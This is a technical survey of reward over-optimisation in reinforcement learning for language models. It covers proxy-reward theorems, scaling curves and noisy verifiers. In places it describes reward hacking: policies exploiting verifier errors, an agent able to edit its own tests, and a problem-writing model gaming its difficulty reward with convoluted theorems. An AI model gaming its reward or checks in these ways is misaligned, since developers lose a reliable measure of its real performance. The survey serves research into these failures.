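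Whether optimisation is safe depends on how the tails of V and X compare. The symmetry argument for u/2 does not require a normal distribution, so if V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, half of a high score is still true reward on average.

Two things limit how much this theorem explains. It proves that disastrous policies exist near the starting policy, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an optimiser with a fixed penalty would more likely let the divergence grow, which might allow true reward to grow too. They are more worried about methods that cap the divergence. The reward models they examined also don't seem to have heavy tails. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33,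 but the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out text with a far higher score.

### Errors that depend on quality

If true reward falls even though the error has light tails, the remaining possible cause is dependence between the error and true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds normal error with variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and equals true reward otherwise.

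Responses that score above 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74. Raise the threshold to 3 and the average drops to about 0.34, because most of the high scorers are now mediocre responses with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limit for ever-higher thresholds as 0. It is really 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need slightly less luck. Either way, true reward stops growing while the proxy climbs forever.)

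Leaving something out of the proxy also makes its errors depend on quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). As Skalse and colleagues summarise the result, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can drive true reward arbitrarily low if each feature has diminishing returns and each further improvement in one requires giving up more of the others.

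In a simplified version, a policy divides a fixed effort between accuracy, a, and clarity, 1 − a. The true reward is log a + log(1 − a), and the proxy is log a alone. If the policy starts at a = 0.2, its true reward is −1.83. Optimising the proxy first raises this to −1.39, at a = 0.5, because accuracy was too low. The true reward then falls to −4.62 by a = 0.99, and keeps falling without limit as a approaches 1. Omitting clarity from the proxy does so much damage because the two features compete for effort. If accuracy could rise without reducing clarity, the policy would only miss a chance to write more clearly.

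### When to stop

A developer who has some idea how wrong the proxy is could stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to work out when to stop.

A policy can be described by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward measures how far its list lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions with an angle θ between them.

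Steepest ascent moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the polytope, then moves along the face. Each time it turns, the proxy gain per unit of distance falls. While the direction of travel is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, every reward within θ of the proxy must be rising. Beyond that angle, some reward the designer might have meant is falling. A cautious developer should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate. If θ could be as large as 30°, that means stopping when the gain drops below half its initial rate.

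The rule needs a trustworthy bound on θ, and it gives up some improvement whenever the proxy is better than the bound assumes. Karwowski and colleagues also ran 30,400 trials in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. True reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the trials. The trials did not include language models, but they show that optimising a wrong proxy often causes no such drop.

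Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a starting point that is easier to measure, the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because higher speeds are associated with shorter journeys in ordinary driving. They count a run as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. If the true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting value, the run is over-optimised as this report uses the term, but it does not meet their definition of reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

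Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) between occupancy measures rather than the KL divergence between choices of action. For single responses, χ² takes the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it under the starting policy.

A short derivation shows why this works. Divide the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Measured in standard deviations of the proxy, the remainder varies by √(1 − r²). A policy at divergence χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. The true reward must therefore be above its starting level whenever

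proxy gain > √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The largest proxy gain possible at that divergence is √χ². With r = 0.9, the policy is safe as long as its proxy gain is at least 44% of that maximum, and with r = 0.5 the gain must be at least 87%. These thresholds again follow the sin θ rule, with cos θ = r.

Chi-squared divergence also guards much better against rare, extremely high rewards. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a χ² of about one million. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on occupancy measures in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. In all four, these penalties led to a higher true reward than the usual penalty on action probabilities. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a high correlation between proxy and true reward on ordinary responses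 is no evidence about responses that the starting policy almost never writes.

### When few outcomes are good

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent for full optimisation to be safe. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy score. That score depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

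A robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm. A brilliant robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world, and nearly all rearrangements are bad. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold set between these two cases. To stay above the threshold V†, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ b) bits

of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that the agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The number b is slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary goal, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and b. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to supply a long list of acceptable alternatives.

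With V† = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits. The label on a comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not absurd number. Marklund and colleagues are far more pessimistic because they suppose that identifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of such outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how rare good outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

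The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, whereas learned rewards are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards. They argue that grouping helps little if the members of a group tend to be possible or impossible together.

They also prove that, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than acting without information, provided that the uninformed choices are not all equally good. Their model therefore predicts that optimising such a proxy is useful up to a point but disastrous if continued without limit.

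### Pass-or-fail rewards

A verifier gives 1 or 0. If the true reward is also 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, neither reward has a heavy tail. No response can score above 1, so a policy that produces a rare high-scoring response one time in a thousand gains at most 0.001 in average reward from it.

Skalse and colleagues' condition remains as strict as before. Suppose a verifier always accepts one particular wrong response. If a policy that is right half the time and rejected the other half switches to always giving that response, acceptance rises from 50% to 100% and correctness falls from 50% to 0. An imperfect verifier can still satisfy the condition if it errs at random, with one error rate for all correct responses and another for all wrong ones, and accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. Its average reward then rises linearly with correctness, so it ranks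 policies in the same order as correctness does.

Systematic errors can't be independent of quality here, because only a wrong response can be wrongly accepted. The ideal optimiser multiplies each response's probability by e^(λU), which is the same factor for every accepted response, so the share of each prompt's accepted responses that are wrong doesn't change. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of the responses to a prompt, including every correct one, and 10% of those it accepts are wrong. As λ grows, acceptance rises towards 100% and correctness rises from 36% towards 90%. With a fixed verifier whose accepted responses are correct more often than its rejected ones, this optimiser saturates and does not over-optimise.

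True reward can therefore fall only if training favours accepted errors over correct responses that earn the same reward. The reward does not create this bias, but the policy might, because one trick that defeats every test suite may be easier to learn than the separate skills that each problem requires. Whether errors make up a growing share of accepted responses during training is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the policy as much as the verifier.

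Safety then depends on which errors the verifier accepts and how likely the policy is to produce them, rather than on the tail of the error. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses over its whole training run, so an accepted error with a fixed one-in-a-billion chance per response would probably never have appeared. But training on related behaviour can make such an error more likely, and a more capable policy may start with a higher chance of producing it. The same verifier can therefore be safe for one policy and unsafe for another.

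A test suite that ignores readability gives no extra reward for sacrificing more of it once every response passes, whereas an unbounded score could keep rewarding the sacrifice. Marklund and colleagues' warning still applies to bounded rewards, because their simplest worked case uses rewards of 0 and 1. A checker that compares final answers is protected because the policy can affect little else, whereas an agent that can edit its own tests has many more ways to pass.

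| Condition | What follows | Main assumptions | With a pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does (Skalse and colleagues) | No proxy gain can lower true reward | Finite states and actions; all stochastic policies allowed | Fails with any systematic accepted error; survives uniform random errors |
| Error is independent, with a light tail | True reward keeps rising, at half the proxy's rate if both are normal with equal variance | Ideal reweighting of responses | Systematic errors can't be independent, but ideal reweighting keeps the hacked share constant |
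| Error's tail is not much heavier than the true reward's (Kwa and colleagues) | If it is, proxy reward can grow without limit for no true gain, even under a KL penalty | Unbounded scores | Always holds; reachable accepted errors matter instead |
| No omitted feature competes with a rewarded one (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | If one does, true reward can fall without limit | Diminishing returns; rising costs | Pressure on the omitted feature ends once every response passes |
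| Angle between the rewards is at most θ (Karwowski and colleagues) | Stopping in time prevents a fall | Known bound on θ; steepest ascent | Applies, but someone must audit the verifier to bound θ |
| Proxy correlates with true reward at the start (Laidlaw and colleagues) | True reward stays above its starting level under a strong enough χ² penalty | Known correlation; limited divergence | Applies near the starting policy; doesn't cover accepted errors that appear later |
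| Proxy carries enough information, or optimisation is limited (Marklund and colleagues) | Otherwise a fully capable agent causes catastrophe | Independent rewards across outcomes; few of them good | Applies most to agents that can change what the verifier checks |

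## Compute curves under checkable rewards, and why they flatten

With a fixed pass-or-fail verifier, ideal reweighting of responses raises the true reward to a limit, where it stays. Real training runs with verifiers also level off, usually well below that limit. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out where runs level off, about a quarter of them on a single run of an 8-billion-parameter model.

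### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues described the pass rate R on their 1,000 held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is training compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

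The formula is easier to read in terms of f, the share of the eventual gain that the run has made so far. It then becomes f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B, so each doubling of compute multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) by 2^B. With R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61 and B = 2, each doubling multiplies them by four:

| Compute | Share of eventual gain | Pass rate | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 0.455 | |
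| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 0.548 | 0.093 |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 0.592 | 0.044 |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 0.605 | 0.013 |

The starting pass rate is illustrative, but A and B are close to the values Khatri and colleagues fitted for their standard recipe. That recipe had a C_mid of about 2,500 GPU-hours, so the last row corresponds to about 20,000 GPU-hours.

For the 100,000-hour run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when the pass rate climbs quickly before settling into the S-shape. The fit gave A = 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the predicted path. On the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the compute added about 5% of the eventual gain.

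The estimated ceiling, A, depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, R = A − D/C^B, the usual choice for pre-training. Fitted to the same part of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times. Three repeats of the standard recipe differed little, suggesting a margin of error of about 0.02 on A. Still, the ceiling is an extrapolation. The 100,000-hour run tests a forecast over only one doubling of compute, and a run with a larger model tests one over slightly less than a tripling.

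The vertical axis also needs care. The programs that marked the mathematics answers (SymPy and Math-Verify) discard the model's reasoning and check only its final answer, and unit tests marked the code. The same kinds of check supplied the training reward. So 0.645 is a ceiling on *accepted* answers, and it is a ceiling on correct ones only if the checker is exact. (Random checker errors can also lower a ceiling or slow the approach to it.)

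### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues' larger runs give these fits:

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, 768 responses per step, 16 per prompt | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer responses (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 responses per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 512 responses per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
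| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| 8 responses per prompt | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 32 responses per prompt | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

Model size made the most difference. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer responses and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but each roughly quadrupled C_mid. A developer who compared batch sizes after a few thousand GPU-hours would have picked the smaller batch because it was ahead at that point, even though the larger batch does better later.

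The number of responses per prompt had little effect when the total batch stayed the same. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for grade-school mathematics problems. Runs with 5 and 64 responses per prompt reached about the same peak, but those with 5 used less compute to get there.

The evidence on the training algorithm is more confusing. Khatri and colleagues started from a basic GRPO-like recipe and changed one component at a time, and two changes raised the ceiling a lot. One was replacing the loss function from a method called DAPO with an alternative called CISPO. DAPO's loss ignores a token in a successful response once its probability has risen by more than a set ratio. CISPO caps that token's weight but keeps learning from it, and performance levelled off much higher. The other change was to numerical precision. The machines that generate responses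 and those that update the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and calculating the final layer in 32-bit precision on both raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Then they combined the best choices and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. No single removal changed A by more than the margin of error, even when the component was the loss or the precision fix, but removals did change how fast the curve rose. Several components probably guard against the same instabilities, so when most of them are in place, removing one makes little difference to A.

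This also accounts for some disagreement over which choices matter. Khatri and colleagues' abstract lists the order of training problems and the method of coordinating the machines among choices that mainly affect speed. Yet in their one-at-a-time tests, permanently dropping problems that had become too easy raised the ceiling, and according to an appendix, the coordination method does too. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, lists loss design, curriculum and precision as mostly affecting speed, and data, verifier quality, context length and architecture as affecting the ceiling. That division fits the removal tests better than the earlier tests. Defects in a recipe can lower the ceiling, but once they are fixed, the ceiling seems to depend on the model, the tasks and how long the model can reason.

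### Straight lines and S-curves

Other groups describe the same kind of training with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the gain per unit of log C, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds about 0.69b to the score, with no ceiling.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both formulas to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other added 5,000 coding problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the fitted lines rise by 3.9 percentage points per doubling of compute for the mathematics run and 6.6 for the mixed run. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200, where the fitting range ended. They then continued the runs to step 350,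 which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line than the mixed run, which began to saturate, so that the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

The formulas agree for a while because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Differentiating the S-curve gives its slope in log C:

slope = B (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀)

The slope is largest halfway between the starting score and the ceiling, and small near both. It stays within 10% of its maximum over a little less than one doubling of compute when B = 2, and over almost two doublings when B = 1. A straight line therefore works as a local approximation in the middle of a run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line because its runs stopped before the plateau, and in that range many values of A fitted about equally well.

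A line that never flattens must eventually predict a score above 100%. At 3.9 points per doubling of compute, the mathematics run would need about 17 more doublings, or 130,000 times the compute, to reach a perfect AIME score, but its curve will almost certainly flatten long before that.

Ceilings fitted to runs that stop early are unreliable. For the mathematics run on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the best-fitting S-curve had a ceiling of A = 1.0, the highest value Cheng and colleagues allowed. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same scores gave a fitted ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Forecasts for coding and planning were also less reliable than those for mathematics. The S-curve has been tested over more compute, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, but Khatri and colleagues tested it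 on held-out problems from the training collection, where scores are easier to forecast than on outside benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a model in which training shifts probability between a fixed set of strategies. Each formula is accurate over a short stretch of the run. In the main text, they report error bounds below 1% for stretches where the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises by up to 30 points, but in an appendix they give bounds of 4.9% for the S-curve and 1.75% for the line in one such case. The theory therefore explains the curves' shapes but doesn't establish that extrapolating them is reliable.

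### Why gains stop when the reward is right

The pass rate can't exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten even with an exact verifier. But most of the ceilings above are between 0.58 and 0.71, far enough below 1 to need another explanation.

The curves flatten partly because training runs out of informative problems. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of n responses with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For 16 responses, that is about 0.003% at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9, and 85% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. GRPO therefore learns mostly from problems the policy solves some of the time, and successful training turns these into problems it solves almost every time.

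Chen, Zheng and colleagues recorded this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on separate test problems stayed at around 72%. The reward was still correct, but the policy was overfitting. Training on a reward for final outcomes can stop improving test accuracy in this way well before the policy has mastered the subject. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, too, more compute meant more passes over the same problems.

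Problems can also be so hard that the policy almost never samples a correct answer to reward. At a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 responses contains a success, and many tasks are far harder. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains such low rates by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the policy has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts.

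The same arithmetic shows how training can get past the barrier. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step from 60% to 80%, the policy solves the 20-step problem about once in 87 attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to start working on it directly. A problem that was out of reach at the start can therefore become useful later if it shares steps with problems the policy can already solve. If it needs a step the policy never takes, practice on other problems won't help.

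The third cause is loss of variety. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible responses, and it is zero when the policy always writes the same one. Training on sampled responses tends to reduce entropy. A correct solution that is already common gets sampled and reinforced more often, so it becomes more probable at the expense of other correct solutions that earn the same reward. The ideal optimiser of the previous section would multiply the probabilities of all these solutions by the same factor. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a small KL penalty is enough to preserve the starting policy's proportions among valid strategies, but without any penalty the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most common at the start. A policy that explores less is also less likely to solve a problem it has never solved before.

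Researchers disagree about how well entropy predicts the ceiling. Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that it predicts performance, but Khatri and colleagues dispute this. Entropy fell in all their runs and followed nearly the same path per step with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses, yet the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks. So entropy alone can't explain performance, though losing it can still ruin a run. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems and found that CISPO, the loss function that Khatri and colleagues recommend, was the worst of three baselines because its entropy collapsed. They measured how many problems the model had *ever* solved, which depends more on variety than an average pass rate does.

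### New abilities or sharper old ones

If a policy can learn only from what it already samples, reinforcement learning with verifiers may add no abilities. Researchers test this with *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and Pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might start out solving each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten, so its Pass@256 is nearly 100%. If after training it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never, Pass@1 rises to 72% while Pass@256 falls to 80%.

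In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts their starting models matched or overtook them. The researchers concluded that the training had not extended what the models could do. The ProRL project provided contrary evidence the same year, after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. Its developers reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not produce, and that it improved most where the starting model had been weakest.

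*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) re-measured that model's scores with 32 attempts per problem and standard settings. The model roughly matched or beat its developers' reported scores on four of six benchmarks. It scored 2.5 points lower than reported on AIME 2024 and 8.7 points lower on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. So the reported accuracy is mostly real, but Pass@1 alone can't show whether the model already had the ability before reinforcement learning.

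Later work finds both effects, sometimes in the same model. These are some of Cheng and colleagues' results for the Qwen model trained on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

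Not all of these changes in Pass@1024 mean much. Each AIME has 30 questions, and two questions account for the whole change in each year. On three of those four, the model with any successes had between one and three in 1,024 attempts, so another round of sampling could have reversed the result. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions with four options. Random guessing would get 99% of them within 16 attempts, so its Pass@1024 says almost nothing about reasoning, and the small fall may only mean that the trained model guesses less widely. (Tu and colleagues describe a stricter version of Pass@k that also requires valid reasoning. It often shows larger gains from training.)

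BoxNet, a planning task in which robots move boxes to targets, gives stronger evidence. Before mathematics training, a second model, Gemma, failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved the problem in 749 of 1,024 attempts. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so training may have made a very rare behaviour common. In practice, though, a rise from under 0.3% to 73% is a new ability.

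Cheng and colleagues also had a language model classify the solution methods in 16 responses per question, before and after training. The trained Qwen model used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a method absent from the starting model's 16. That figure may overstate how many methods were new, because a method that the starting model uses in 5% of its responses would be missing from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time.

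Chen and colleagues argue that Pass@k falls because training continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost always include a success. Further training on that problem can't improve Pass@256, but it can still make the model's responses less varied. In their run, Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. With no successes to reinforce, these updates could only make failed responses less likely, and a model trained with GRPO would have learned nothing from the same attempts.

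Their argument goes a little too far in treating every problem with one observed success as finished. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will occasionally succeed within eight attempts, but its Pass@256 on that problem is only 23%. Reinforcing that rare success would extend the model's range. They also found that some problems the starting model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, even as a larger number stopped being solvable. An overall fall in Pass@k can therefore hide newly solvable problems.

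Two other papers support parts of the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's output probabilities but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which is only a narrow test of the broader claim. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects problems the starting model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve those problems, which the overall Pass@1 score did not show. The tests covered one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

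On this evidence, it is too strong to claim either that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities or that it reliably adds new ones. The starting model, the training problems and the benchmark all influence which effect dominates. Whether these runs are over-optimised depends on the true reward. If it is the accuracy of one answer, the runs rise and flatten. If it is the ability to find a solution in many attempts, as it might be for a developer who pairs the model with a proof checker, then Chen and colleagues' run is over-optimised, because Pass@256 fell while the training reward kept rising, which can happen even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

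### Tasks that grow with the policy

All these ceilings apply to a fixed set of problems. If harder problems were added as the policy improved, there would always be some that it solved on some attempts but not others, and it could keep learning from those.

Competitive games do this automatically. In *self-play*, a policy plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and the outcome remains uncertain. The rules of Go also give an exact reward, and programs that learned through self-play became far stronger than any human. Yet in 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, in most games. The opponents were not good at Go, but they had found unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged. The reward was right in every game KataGo had played in training, but an exact reward can only test a program on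 the positions that come up, and self-play had rarely if ever produced these.

Mathematics has no opponent, so another model has to invent the problems. Bailey and colleagues used a Solver, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, and a Conjecturer, which invents practice theorems. A program checks every proof. The researchers began with 3,323 target theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean. For each target the Solver had not yet proved, the Conjecturer wrote a related, easier theorem. The Conjecturer received a higher reward for theorems the Solver rarely proved, and no reward for theorems the Solver never proved or for the 30% it found easiest.

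This reward is flawed because a theorem can be hard simply because its statement is messy. In long runs that rewarded difficulty alone, the Conjecturer learned to write messy theorems, and over 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". These were hard enough to earn reward but helped little with the targets. Lean still checked every proof correctly, but the reward for writing problems was a weak proxy that the Conjecturer learned to exploit.

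To address this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty score. Within 80 rounds, the system with the Guide passed the fitted ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run, and its own fitted ceiling was 7% higher. The ceiling varied by about 1.1% across repeated fits, so the difference is probably real. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated responses, the small model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model proves in four attempts at each, though the small model's search was far longer.

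Their measure also makes long runs look better than they are, because it counts a theorem as solved once any attempt has succeeded. The curve can't fall even if the Solver later loses the ability to prove that theorem. Generated problems raised the curve's ceiling but did not remove it.

The other parts of the system can fail too. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the Conjecturer, the Solver soon exhausted the kinds of problem the Conjecturer produced. When the Solver's entropy collapsed, the Conjecturer lost the signal it needed to learn which problems were useful. The Guide's judgement also came partly from Bailey and colleagues, who read the theorems from a long test run before the main experiment, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

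## Random verifier errors: slower learning or a lower ceiling

A verifier that errs at random, but accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, still ranks policies in the right order. Training might still reach the best policy very slowly, or stop short of it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a noisy verifier and predicts that the noise changes only the speed of learning.

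### One equation, three outcomes

Take a single problem, which the policy answers wrongly with probability p. The verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate δFP (false positives) and rejects right ones at a rate δFN (false negatives). *Youden's index*, J, is the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones:

J = 1 − δFP − δFN

An exact verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The equation for p takes four steps:

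1. The verifier accepts a share q = 1 − δFN − Jp of all responses, so the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. In GRPO, a right answer therefore has an average advantage of Jp/σ and a wrong one −J(1 − p)/σ, which leaves a gap of J/σ between them.
3. Let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the parameter that training adjusts, and η the learning rate. Averaged over the responses, one update changes z by −η(J/σ)p(1 − p).
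4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With t counting updates,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, however noisy the verifier is (unless p starts at exactly 1, when there are no right answers to reinforce). If J is zero, p moves only at random, because each update uses only a few responses. If J is negative, p rises towards 1.

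Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. They flipped a test suite's verdicts at chosen rates, did five runs of 1,410 updates at each setting, and measured accuracy on 594 held-out problems with the original tests. Accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

| J | δFP | δFN | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
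| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The equation predicts the direction of change correctly, but it is less accurate about the size. At J = −0.1, it predicts that the policy will start changing about a fifteenth as fast as with the exact verifier, yet the policy lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these responses no reward regardless of their content, which would lower J further.

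The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because σ depends on which errors the verifier makes. False positives slow the policy more than an equal rate of false negatives while it is wrong more than half the time, and less once it is right more than half the time. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts that the run with only false negatives learns 2.3 times as fast as the run with only false positives, and it gained 1.8 times as much. That agreement may be partly luck, because the equation also gives the J = 0.7 run about the same starting speed as the run with only false negatives, but the J = 0.7 run gained almost twice as much. The equation applies to one problem at a time, while the 12.8% is an average over problems of very different difficulty.

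### The last few errors

False negatives matter most near the end of training. Suppose first that δFP = 0.2 and δFN = 0, so J = 0.8. As p approaches 0, the verifier accepts nearly everything and σ shrinks like √(0.8p). The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −η√0.8 p^(3/2), and its solution approaches

p ≈ 4/(0.8 η²t²) = 5/(ηt)²

Now let the verifier also reject 10% of right answers, so that J = 0.7. However accurate the policy becomes, σ stays near √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −η(0.7/0.3)p², which gives

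p ≈ 0.43/(ηt)

| Verifier | Late formula for p | ηt at 1% wrong | ηt at 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4/(ηt)² | 20 | 63 |
| δFP = 0.2 | 5/(ηt)² | 22 | 71 |
| δFP = 0.2, δFN = 0.1 | 0.43/(ηt) | 43 | 430 |

These approximations become more accurate as p shrinks. False positives alone barely matter at this stage, because every rejection still marks a wrong answer and dividing by a small σ magnifies its effect. With 10% false negatives as well, a policy that is 99% right gets about twelve rejections of right answers for every rejection of a wrong one.

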